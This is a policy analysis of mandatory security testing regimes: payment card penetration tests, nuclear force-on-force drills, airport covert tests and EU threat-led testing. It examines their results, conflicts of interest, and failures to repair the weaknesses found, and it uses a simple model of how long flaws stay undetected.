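# Mandatory adversarial testing in compliance regimes: its record and what AI agent regulation can borrow

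## What a testing mandate requires and how to judge its results

Adversarial testing means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Many organisations commission such tests by choice, but under a testing mandate, a law, standard or contract makes the test a condition of operating, selling or getting paid. For example, the payment card industry's security standard requires an attack from outside at least every 12 months and after any significant change, according to WithPCI's copy of the rule, *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*. Nuclear plants, cloud suppliers to the US government, large banks and makers of medical devices have their own mandates, and lawmakers have begun to write testing duties for AI.

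A testing mandate's effect on safety depends first on the kind of test it requires, because "test" can refer to methods that detect very different things.

### What each kind of test can reveal

A vulnerability scan is an automated check that identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known flaws, without exploiting any of them. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the results as "surface" vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that exist in isolation. Intruders combine weaknesses, so three flaws that a scanner rates as low risk may together open a path to the customer database. The handbook warns that such ratings can leave readers "falsely confident". Scanners also report many flaws that do not exist and miss flaws that are not yet in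 the database.

A penetration test is a time-limited attempt by skilled testers to break into a defined set of systems. The testers exploit each weakness they find, which proves it is real, and use the access they gain to look for the next. A penetration test can therefore reveal combinations of weaknesses that a scan misses. It cannot reveal everything. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, which carries NIST's more recent text, lists time, resources and skills as the constraints. The two methods are easy to confuse. In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, slides from the body behind the card standard, Young asks whether a penetration test is a vulnerability scan and answers "No, it is not".

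A red team exercise is a simulated attack with a realistic goal, such as moving money out of a bank, and it also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. According to myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, a copy of NIST's text, the attempts may include social engineering, which means tricking staff. Coverage is limited, because a team that reaches the payment system with one stolen password has no reason to catalogue the other ways in. Red teaming also overlaps with penetration testing, since NIST lists the defenders' ability to detect attacks among the things a penetration test can measure. It is therefore more useful to know whether the defenders were expecting the attack than what the contract calls the test.

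A threat-led penetration test is a red team exercise on live systems, based on intelligence about the attackers likely to target that organisation. The term comes from the European Union's financial law *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA. Its definition, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 1 Article 3*, includes mimicking the "tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors". The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), whose preamble says that intelligence gathering is expected to take about four weeks and the active attack at least 12. Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as a working account on the internal network. After that, the exercise measures only what an attacker could do from that point, not whether one could have got there unaided. The test also reveals less about unlikely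 attackers, because it is modelled on likely ones.

Continuous monitoring is the recurring collection of security evidence between full assessments. NIST's glossary entry for information security continuous monitoring defines "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk, which could be daily or quarterly. The evidence doesn't have to come from attacks. *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, from the US government's cloud security programme, FedRAMP, lists continuous monitoring and penetration testing as separate controls. A supplier can therefore meet the official definition of continuous monitoring while going months without adversarial testing.

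### Six decisions in every mandate

After choosing a kind of test, the drafters of a mandate have six more decisions to make. The organisation being tested decides any that the rule does not settle.

Someone has to set the scope of the test, meaning the systems, people and functions that testers may attack. An organisation that can choose the scope freely can leave out the server it worries about most. The European Commission lets the financial firm select the critical functions to test, but tells it to consider their importance to the whole sector, including their symbolic or political status. The authority is responsible for validating choices that could weaken the test.

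The mandate also determines who attacks and who pays them. A tester hired by the target usually wants to be hired again, which can compromise its independence. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of safeguards, treats assessors as sufficiently independent if, for example, the system's owners are not directly involved in contracting them or cannot influence their impartiality. DORA requires banks that supervisors classify as significant to use only external testers. Other financial firms under the rule may use their own staff, but every third test needs external testers, and a mixed team counts as internal.

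A mandate can require tests at fixed intervals, after changes to the system, or both, as the card rule does. Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) reproduces DORA's Article 26, which requires a test at least every three years and lets the authority lengthen or shorten the interval for a particular firm. NIST suggested in 2008 that an annual penetration test, with scans in between, "may be sufficient", citing the cost of testing and the risk of damage. It did not estimate how long flaws last, which seems relevant to choosing an interval.

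How realistic a test is depends on where the attack takes place and who knows about it. The European Commission wants tests to be run on live systems and kept secret, with codenames for each test, because staff who know an attack is coming will be more alert than usual. It accepts the risk of crashes and lost data, so it restricts these tests to firms where the authorities think them justified. NIST instead lets each organisation choose whether its tests are announced or unannounced.

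A rule can require an organisation to repair the weaknesses a test finds, require only a plan to repair them, or require neither. The card standard requires organisations to correct exploitable weaknesses, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 11*. NIST asks for a "plan of action and milestones", a list of intended repairs that the organisation keeps up to date. The list is useful for tracking work, but an organisation can keep it up to date without repairing much, and only a retest shows that a repair worked.

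The last decision is who sees the results. Under FedRAMP, assessment results go to the programme itself and to the agencies that buy the service. In the European scheme, the bank's supervisors help interpret the summary report and the repair plan. However, the European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same bank while the test runs. The worry is that a bank that expects punishment for each finding has a motive to arrange a test that produces few findings.

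### From a finding to fewer breaches

A testing mandate reduces harm only if a tester finds a weakness that an attacker could use, the organisation repairs it, and the repair leaves attackers with fewer ways in or less to take, so that breaches become rarer or smaller. In ritual testing, one of these steps fails but the organisation still passes, so it satisfies the rule while the system stays as insecure as before. The scope may omit the weak system, a finding may sit on the list of planned repairs until the next test records it again, or the organisation may repair flaws that no attacker would have tried to exploit.

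A testing mandate can work even when the test finds nothing, because an organisation that knows the testers are coming may fix its flaws the week before. A clean report therefore does not prove that the test was a mere formality.

The idea of checking as ritual comes from *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power. He describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as financial audit spread to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability, and argues that the demands exceeded what audits could do. Organisations responded by making their work auditable, which did not necessarily improve it. *The System Cannot Fail* (Bruen, 2010), a short review of the book, adds that the routines can end up serving mainly to keep the audit system credible. In security, this could mean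 that certificates are renewed because everyone followed the procedure, whether or not the systems became more secure.

It is unclear how well this describes security testing. Bruen found that the book sometimes lacked empirical support. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses critics' complaint that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", that is, to pick cases where the effect was already present. Such cases can show that ritual happens, but not how often. Nor does Power think that checking must become ritual. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) allows that auditing "may be value-enhancing". *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (2024) raises a more cynical possibility, arguing that policymakers often promote rituals while silently expecting organisations to understand them as such. If that holds for a testing mandate,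 its makers would not see ritual testing as a failure of the rule, and they would not have been willing to draft it more tightly.

### How long a flaw stays open

The early links of the chain lend themselves to arithmetic. Suppose that testers attack a system at regular intervals of T months, that each test has a probability p of detecting a particular flaw, and that repair takes R months after detection. The flaw appears at a random moment between two tests, so the average wait for the next test is T/2. If each test is an independent try, detection takes 1/p tests on average. The first of these comes after T/2 months and each of the remaining 1/p − 1 adds a further T. Adding the repair time gives the expected exposure:

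T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + R = T(1/p − 1/2) + R

| Interval T (months) | Detection probability p | Repair time R (months) | Expected exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 3 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 12.5 |

A yearly test that catches the flaw half the time leaves it open for 21 months on average. Monthly tests of the same quality cut this to 4.5 months. Three of those months are repair time, so from there faster repair would shorten the exposure more than faster testing. But frequent tests are usually cheaper and shallower. If p, the chance that a test catches the flaw, falls to 0.1, monthly testing leaves the flaw open for 12.5 months on average. A yearly test would need to catch the flaw about 77% of the time to do as well, so there is a case for frequent weak tests if the assumptions hold.

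*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of what p is in practice. Ten professionals were paid to attack the same university network of about 8,000 machines, and each was asked for at least ten hours of work. Together they found 49 distinct valid flaws. Each person found between 3 and 13, and most flaws were found by only one or two people each. Their valid findings add up to 69, against 490 if each had found all 49, so the average p was about 0.14. With yearly tests and three months for repair, the formula then gives 82 months, nearly seven years.

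That figure is rough and could be off in either direction. The true average for these testers must be lower than 0.14, because the count leaves out flaws that nobody found. But most commercial tests last one to two weeks, and a longer test should find more. The share of testers who found a flaw also varied widely from flaw to flaw. Eight of the ten professionals found one that gave remote control of a Windows machine, and for a flaw that easy to find, the formula gives 12 months.

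The most important assumption is independence, meaning that each test must be a fresh try with the same chance of success as the one before. A different tester with different habits comes close to meeting it, but the same scanner with the same settings does not. If a tool always detects one half of all flaws and never detects the other, its average p is 0.5, and the formula gives 21 months under yearly testing. But half the flaws actually stay open for nine months, and the rest stay open indefinitely. Monthly runs would shorten the nine months to three and a half but would do nothing for the flaws the tool can't detect.

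Lin and colleagues came across a flaw of this sort. Six of their ten professionals broke into a server through its modern web interface. An older server had the same flaw, but all ten missed it because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page. An AI agent got in by working from the command line instead of a browser. Another round of testers with the same browsers would probably have missed the flaw too. Finding such a flaw takes a different method of attack, and a mandate that specifies only how often to test does not require one.

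### Why the record is hard to read

In almost every industry, three obstacles make it hard to settle these questions by looking at what happened to organisations under mandates.

Organisations keep test reports confidential. They have legitimate reasons to do so, since a good report explains how to break in, but outsiders then cannot tell a thorough test from a careless one. Even a published count of findings would be hard to interpret. In one study, different testers reported between 3 and 13 findings on the same network. A fall from 13 findings to 3 could therefore mean that the organisation had repaired its systems or that it had changed its testing firm.

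There are also hardly any control groups. A mandate usually covers a whole industry at once, which leaves no comparable firms outside it. When a mandate covers only some firms, the regulator has chosen which ones. The European Commission, for example, has required authorities to select firms partly by their importance to the financial sector and the maturity of their technology. Comparing these firms with exempt ones would mix the effect of testing with the effects of size, budget and attractiveness to criminals. Before-and-after comparisons have a similar problem, because attackers change too.

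The third obstacle is that assessors and investigators may judge compliance again after a breach, when they know the intruder's route and can check it against a long list of requirements. If they find a lapse, they count the organisation as non-compliant at the time of the breach, even if its last certificate said otherwise. Defenders of the standard can then report that no compliant organisation has ever suffered a breach, which would be true even if the testing had achieved nothing. A fair count would have to use each organisation's status on the day before the intrusion began.

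## From 1991: attack drills at nuclear plants, airports and weapons programmes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has staged mock attacks on them since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). These drills, called force-on-force exercises, have an unusually public record because the NRC reports each year how often the attackers won. US airports and weapons programmes also undergo simulated attacks. Most of those results are secret, but auditors have checked whether anyone fixed the weaknesses afterwards.

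### How the NRC stages an attack

The NRC first sets a "design basis threat", which describes the assumed equipment, tactics and other characteristics of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The details are secret. The attackers' goal is to destroy a target set. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines this as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage or expose spent fuel. If either of two pumps could cool the reactor, for example, the attackers would have to destroy both.

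Inspectors spend two weeks on site, separated by a two-week break. In the first week, they tour the plant, try out attacks on a tabletop model and write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed plan. According to NRC staff in February 2026, the operator then receives the approved plan so that it can prepare the simulations and the referees' instructions. During the break, the attackers rehearse, and the operator may object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the assumed threat. The assault takes place in the second week on site, with lasers and blanks. One group of guards fights the attackers while another continues to protect the plant.

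An exercise counts as "ineffective" if the attackers simulate destroying every component in the target set, and "marginal" if they simulate destroying only some. It is "indeterminate" if something distorted the outcome, such as guards winning with tactics that were not part of the plant's strategy. Otherwise it is "effective".

After a failure, the plant takes temporary measures where necessary while it works on a lasting repair, and inspectors verify that the plant has entered the weakness in its corrective-action programme. The formal penalty is light, even though the mock attackers in a failed drill destroy everything they need to damage the reactor. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a "Green" finding, the lowest of four grades, which means "very low" significance and requires no further action from the regulator once the plant has corrected the problem.

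### Fewer failures since 2001

Early results were poor. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 had failed to stop mock attackers from simulating a meltdown. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. By his account, the embarrassed industry lobbied against the tests and the NRC cancelled them that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. The NRC reinstated the programme after his allies leaked their concerns to the press, but the agency was soon preparing to let plants run their own exercises while its inspectors watched.

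The attacks of September 11, 2001 ended that plan. The NRC suspended the exercises, redesigned them and relaunched them in November 2004. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations, including force-on-force exercises, at least once every three years.

The Congressional Research Service (2012) counted 136 inspections from the start of the new programme through 2010, usually with three mock attacks each. Ten of those attacks destroyed a complete target set. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections, one of them at a fuel facility. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective.

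| Period | Plants or inspections | Number in which attackers won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1998 | 57 | 27 | 47% |
| 2004–2010 | 136 | at most 10 | at most 7% |
| 2025 | 18 | at most 2 | at most 11% |

The later figures are upper limits because a plant could lose more than one exercise in the same inspection. The rise in 2025, from zero in 2024, means little because the yearly number of ineffective exercises has varied between zero and two since 2018. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. The large drop came between the old programme and the new one, and it has several possible explanations.

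Plants now face fewer attacks per inspection and so have fewer chances to lose, but this cannot explain much of the drop. From 2004 to 2010, attackers won about 2.5% of the time. At that rate, a plant would have to face about 26 attacks to have a 47% chance of losing at least once.

Plants also know in advance when they will be tested. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* (2003) explains that they need warning for safety and to coordinate two sets of guards. The warning probably makes them look better than they would on an ordinary night. But plants had notice in the 1990s too, when they strengthened their defences before the tests and still lost nearly half the time. Notice is therefore more a reason for caution about the results from both periods than an explanation for the difference between them.

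In the NRC's public requirements, the assumed attacker became harder to beat. The NRC ordered a revised threat in April 2003, and in 2007 it expanded the attackers' assumed abilities to include working in several teams and entering from several points. During the changeover, it tested elements of the 2003 threat only to the extent that a plant had already changed its strategy to defend against them. Plants had until October 2004 to finish, so this leniency can't account for the low failure rates of later years. Outsiders cannot check how much of the permitted threat each scenario used, so the attackers in the exercises could still have become easier to beat. The NRC has also never required defences against attacks by jets or drones, so a plant can pass every exercise without being ready for either kind of attack.

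Better defence is the most plausible main explanation for the improvement. Lyman, who has every reason to play it down, calls it significant. NRC staff also report finding fewer weaknesses over time, although the exercises still reveal some that do not show up in a plant's written security plans. But guards who rehearse for the same kind of exercise every three years will also get better at the exercise itself, and the published figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from that.

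### Who plays the attackers

These results are credible only if the attackers try to win. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so in many exercises its attackers would face its own guards. Critics objected that the company would embarrass itself, and perhaps lose a customer, if its attackers did well. Experiments on who pays auditors suggest this kind of worry is reasonable.

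The NRC let the arrangement stand. It replied that the attackers had to be separate from the guard forces and that none of them could take part in an attack on their home plant. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* adds that special operations personnel independently evaluate the attackers' performance. These are sensible protections against attackers losing on purpose. They do less to prevent a contractor from fielding a competent but unimaginative team year after year.

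The 2005 law requires the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results, but lets the NRC decide what is necessary. The industry still manages the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute runs one team, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other.

### Plants take over the drills

In 2026 the NRC decided to stop running the exercises. President Trump had ordered it in May 2025 to revise its security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens", and that July the Nuclear Energy Institute asked it to eliminate NRC-led exercises. NRC staff proposed a milder change in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC would still run two exercises per inspection, but plants could write the scenarios, subject to approval, around targets and attack routes chosen by the NRC.

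The commissioners went further. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in April, approves the plant-written scenarios but keeps one NRC-run exercise per inspection. The NRC will also observe an exercise run by the plant. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC is to observe a single plant-run exercise and run none itself.

The number of mock attacks per inspection greatly affects how long a weakness goes undetected. If one attack in four would expose a plant's weakness and inspections come every three years, the exposure formula for regular testing gives an average time to discovery of 3.7 years with three attacks per inspection, 5.4 years with two and 10.5 years with one. Plants must also hold their own exercises every year, which could reveal the weakness sooner if they are as demanding as the NRC's.

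The case for the change is partly about efficiency. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised security inspections will meet the same goals with about half the resources. NRC staff also argued that the "effective" and "ineffective" labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that dropping them would let plants concentrate on correcting their weaknesses. They added that artificial features such as time-outs can distort the outcome. There is a precedent for the change, since plants already write the scenarios for their emergency-preparedness exercises.

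But the staff also listed drawbacks, including uneven scenarios and doubts about independence. They planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that limits how many of the assumed attacker's abilities a scenario can combine. They also planned to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) calls the planned replacement a "stage-managed event" and argues that it violates the law's requirement on conflicts of interest.

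The critics' best evidence is an acknowledgement by the NRC's own staff that three protections against conflicts of interest don't apply when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The staff listed these as an independent attacking force, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. The NRC could add new protections before the handover, and its staff must deliver a transition plan by June 2028. Without new protections, the arrangement would be close to the scheme that Orrik dismissed before 2001 as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping".

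It will also be harder to tell whether the change does harm. The commissioners approved the new way of describing outcomes, which staff had explained would end formal outcome determinations and require a new format for the annual report to Congress. An ineffective exercise will no longer count as a finding in itself. The commissioners told staff to respond promptly to any "significant declines" in performance, but the most direct public measure of a decline was the number of exercises that defenders lost.

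In June, a separate proposal, NRC (2026), called for cutting the plants' own response drills from four a year to two and requiring each guard to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year. Plants would still hold at least one full exercise annually. The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders. A plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rule if it could show that no attacker within the assumed threat could cause a release above the dose limits, even if no guards or operators responded. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under Trump's order.

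### Weaknesses found and left in place

Airport tests show that testing can achieve little if nobody acts on the results. In covert tests, officials pose as passengers and try to carry weapons or fake explosives through a checkpoint. In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results showing that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners had missed the items in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 96%. Four years later, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, told Congress that covert tests were still revealing "persistent and troubling problems" (DHS OIG 2019).

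In 2015 the TSA set up a procedure to deal with weaknesses that affected the whole system, and its inspectors submitted nine that they had found in covert tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the procedure had formally resolved none of the nine by September 2018. In some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible for starting work.

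GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) found that the TSA had updated screener training in response to covert tests, even though none of the weaknesses had been formally resolved. But the underlying problem dated back to at least 2008, when GAO reported that the TSA had no systematic way to ensure that anyone considered its testers' recommendations. After the 2019 audit, the TSA's parent department added deadlines and milestones to the procedure, including one for assigning each weakness to an owner, according to GAO testimony.

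GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* found a similar problem in weapons programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing from 2012 to 2017 had weaknesses that could threaten their missions. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. One system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

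Earlier assessments had already found some of these weaknesses. According to one test report, a programme had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but it had not been implemented because of contractor error. In another test, the team exploited ten weaknesses from earlier assessments. GAO chose these cases as examples and gives no overall repair rate, so 1 in 20 may not be typical.

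In both cases the testers did their job, but the process after the test failed. That process needs someone responsible for each repair, a deadline, and a check that the repair works. Responsibility is clearer at nuclear plants, where the repair falls to the company that holds the licence and NRC inspectors follow it up. Weapons programmes face a further difficulty because a faulty software update could bring down an aircraft. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, but that fully testing an update could take months. A shorter deadline would not help that programme unless it could also test its updates faster.

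## From 2004: yearly penetration tests in the payment card industry

In the weapons programmes that GAO audited, testers broke in through weaknesses that earlier testers had reported. The payment card industry's mandate addresses that failure by requiring a company to correct the weaknesses its testers can exploit and then repeat the test. The rule came from the card brands rather than a legislature. In the early 2000s Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each ran a security programme for businesses that handled their cards, so a shop that accepted several brands faced several sets of rules. In December 2004 the brands adopted a single set, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). They founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

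### Enforcement by contract

The Council writes the standard, but the card brands and the banks enforce it. According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019), a merchant sends compliance reports to its acquirer, the bank that collects its card payments, and the acquirer has to satisfy the card brands. A merchant that fails can lose its account and can then no longer take cards. For most shops that would be a far heavier penalty than anything the NRC imposes on a nuclear plant after a failed exercise.

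The amount of outside checking depends on how many card transactions a merchant handles in a year. A merchant with more than six million needs an on-site assessment by a "qualified security assessor", a firm approved by the Council. The on-site assessment may be optional for merchants with between one and six million. Smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and must pass a quarterly vulnerability scan run by an "approved scanning vendor", also approved by the Council. Most online merchants are small, so they rely on the scans and their own answers. The questionnaires also require different tests, as CompliancePoint's *PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning and Penetration Testing Requirements* explains. The yearly penetration test therefore applies mainly to companies whose own systems handle card data.

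Large or small, the company under assessment chooses its assessor or scanning vendor and pays the bill.

### What Requirement 11 asks for

PCI DSS has 12 requirements, and the eleventh covers testing. The PCI Security Standards Council published the current version, 4.0.1, as *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The main tests in Requirement 11 are as follows.

| Test | Minimum frequency | Who may do it | What the company must repair |
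|---|---|---|---|
| Internal vulnerability scan | Every 3 months and after significant change | Qualified staff or outsiders, independent of the system | Flaws the company itself ranks as high-risk or critical |
| External vulnerability scan | Every 3 months and after significant change | An approved scanning vendor for the quarterly scans | Flaws that fail the scan, normally those scored 4.0 or higher |
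| Internal and external penetration tests | Every 12 months and after significant change | Qualified staff or outsiders, independent of the system | Exploitable weaknesses, in line with the company's own risk ranking |
| Penetration test of network segmentation | Every 12 months (6 for service providers) and after changes to the segmentation | Qualified staff or outsiders, independent of the system | Exploitable weaknesses, in line with the company's own risk ranking |

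The 4.0 threshold is a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. The company cannot change this threshold for external scans. Inside the network, it sets the threshold itself, so a company that wants a short repair list has a reason to rank its flaws leniently. Since March 2025 it has also had to deal with the lower-ranked flaws, but on a timetable based on its own risk analysis.

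To comply, a company must pass its scans as well as run them on time. The PCI Security Standards Council explains in an FAQ that a company fails the requirement if it lacks four passing scans for the last 12 months because it scheduled them badly or left flaws unrepaired from one period to the next.

The standard sets rules for how penetration tests are done as well as how often. Testers must cover the whole perimeter of the systems that hold card data, attack from both inside and outside the network, test applications as well as the network, and consider the threats and weaknesses that the company experienced in the past year. The standard's guidance calls penetration testing "a highly manual process" and says that merely trying to exploit the results of a scan is inadequate. After the company repairs the weaknesses found, testers must attack again to confirm that the repairs worked. The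 standard sets no deadline in days for the repairs or the repeat test.

The standard also sets oddly loose requirements for who does the testing. A company must hire an approved vendor for its quarterly external scans, which are largely automated, but anyone qualified and independent may do the penetration test, which depends much more on skill. The guidance suggests looking at a tester's certificates and experience, and adds that a test that found nothing is "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". That is good advice, but the assessor's task is to verify that the test met the listed conditions, which don't include finding anything, so a company that hires a weak tester and receives a report with no findings can still pass.

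### How segmentation shrinks the test

The testing under Requirement 11 depends on which systems are in scope. The standard covers the "cardholder data environment", meaning the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and any system with an unrestricted connection to them. It also covers anything that could affect the security of that environment, such as a server that checks passwords. If a company's network has no internal barriers, the entire network is in scope.

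Segmentation means separating the card systems from the rest of the network, usually with firewalls. It is optional, but the PCI Security Standards Council strongly recommends it because it may lower the cost of the assessment and the risk to card data.

Suppose a retailer has 2,000 machines and only 50 of them handle cards. If it isolates the 50 properly, a thief who steals an office worker's password can't reach any card numbers. Testers with two weeks can also examine 50 machines far more thoroughly than 2,000. But if the isolation exists only on the network diagram, the retailer has excused 1,950 machines from testing even though an attacker could use any of them to reach the cards. The retailer saves the same amount either way, and its paperwork looks the same.

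Under the standard, a system is out of scope only if it could not affect the security of the card systems even after an attacker had taken it over. The company must confirm its scope every 12 months. Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies* lists this duty as new in version 4.0. The assessor must also check that the segmentation is adequate. These checks are in addition to the penetration test of the segmentation.

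This last safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. The guidance allows testers to use techniques such as port scanning, which shows whether machines on one side of a barrier can open connections to the other. But many barriers have a deliberate opening, such as one that lets an administrator log in to maintain the payment servers. An attacker who steals the administrator's password can use that opening, and a port scan would record it as permitted traffic. The internal penetration test ought to catch this, since testers must also attack the card systems from the company's other internal networks, but how persistently they do so depends on the tester.

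### Heartland and Target

Two of the largest card thefts in US history began outside the card systems, at companies that had recently passed their assessments.

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for other businesses. In late December 2007 attackers entered its corporate network by SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web form that passes them to the database unchecked. An assessor certified Heartland as compliant in April 2008, when the attackers were probably already on the corporate network. They later reached the payment network and installed software that copied card data as it passed through. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009, and US prosecutors later estimated that about 130 million card numbers had been stolen. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, complained that the assessors' audits had been worthless. He had an obvious interest in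 blaming the assessors, but the events make it hard to believe that the test was thorough.

The retailer Target received its certificate in September 2013. In November attackers logged in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, moved through the network to the tills and installed software that read cards as customers paid. They took about 40 million card numbers. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the loss to insecure practices in Target's internal networks. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2015 that consultants who examined the network after the breach found almost nothing separating the tills from the rest of it, and that they reached the tills of one store through a set of deli scales in another.

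If that account is right, Target's network was segmented largely in name only, and its certificate depended on a boundary that an attacker could simply cross. According to Target's annual report for that year, the assessor's finding of compliance covered only "the portion of our network that handles payment card information".

### "No breached company was compliant"

Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009. That month Ellen Richey, then Visa's head of risk, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. By the industry's account, Heartland's certificate showed only that it was compliant on one day in April, and the attackers got in because the company let its controls lapse afterwards.

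Part of this is reasonable. An assessment is a snapshot, and a firewall rule that was correct in April may be wrong by June. Assessors also make mistakes and can certify a company that never met the standard.

However, the answer is close to circular as evidence that the standard works, because it relies on judgements made after the breach. PCI DSS requires companies to repair exploitable weaknesses and detect intrusions, so almost any successful attack implies that the company broke a requirement. In its annual report, Target told investors that it expected the card brands' investigator to claim it had been non-compliant, despite the certificate from a few months earlier. The brands also have a financial interest in that judgement, because non-compliance helps them recover fraud losses from the breached company's bank, which passes the bill on to the company.

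A fairer method would be to check whether each company held a certificate on the day before the intrusion. Target would then count as a certified company that suffered a breach, and Heartland's first intrusion would need checking against its previous certificate. Alternatively, investigators could assess the records of breached and unbreached companies without knowing which had been breached.

If certified companies fall out of compliance within months so often that lapses can explain every breach, as the defence implies, then a yearly certificate is weak evidence of compliance for the rest of the year.

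In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered nine of the firms that assess compliance and issue the certificates to explain how often they found clients non-compliant, how much say clients had over the assessment, and how they handled conflicts of interest. The share of failures would have been especially useful, since a firm that almost never fails a paying client either has unusually compliant clients or is too lenient. The FTC does not seem to have published a report on the answers.

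### Compliance between assessments

The nearest public substitute is the *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) from Verizon, one of the nine firms. It collects results from interim assessments, which are rehearsals held several months before the annual assessment. Nearly all the organisations in the data had passed an assessment before. The rehearsal should show whether a company keeps its controls working all year or fixes them only for the annual assessment.

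| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The figures in the middle column look alarming because an organisation drops out of it if it lacks a single control. Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* reported the 2019 figure, but the average organisation that year still had more than 92% of the controls in place. Perfect scores were much rarer in 2023 than in 2015, yet the average organisation was missing fewer controls. Verizon suggests that preparing for version 4.0 took up time and attention in 2023.

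Requirement 11, which covers testing, ranked last of the 12 requirements for full compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023, and it had the largest share of missing controls in eight of those ten years. In 2023 only 47.6% of organisations met it in full, and 9.1% of its controls were missing.

Within Requirement 11, 67.7% of organisations had the penetration testing controls fully in place, and 10.9% of those controls were missing. For vulnerability scans, the figures were worse, with 61.5% of organisations fully compliant and 14.3% of controls missing, although scans are cheaper and easier to run. This is probably because scans are due four times as often, which gives companies more chances to miss one. A fifth of organisations could not show external scans for each of the last four quarters. A company can repair a firewall the week before the assessor arrives, but it can't make up a scan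 it missed in an earlier quarter.

About 15% also lacked proof that they had fixed the exploitable weaknesses found in their penetration test and then retested. Some may have been partway through the repairs, since this was an interim assessment. Slightly fewer, 14%, lacked sufficient evidence for their latest internal test. As with airports and weapons, some companies did the test but did not finish the repairs.

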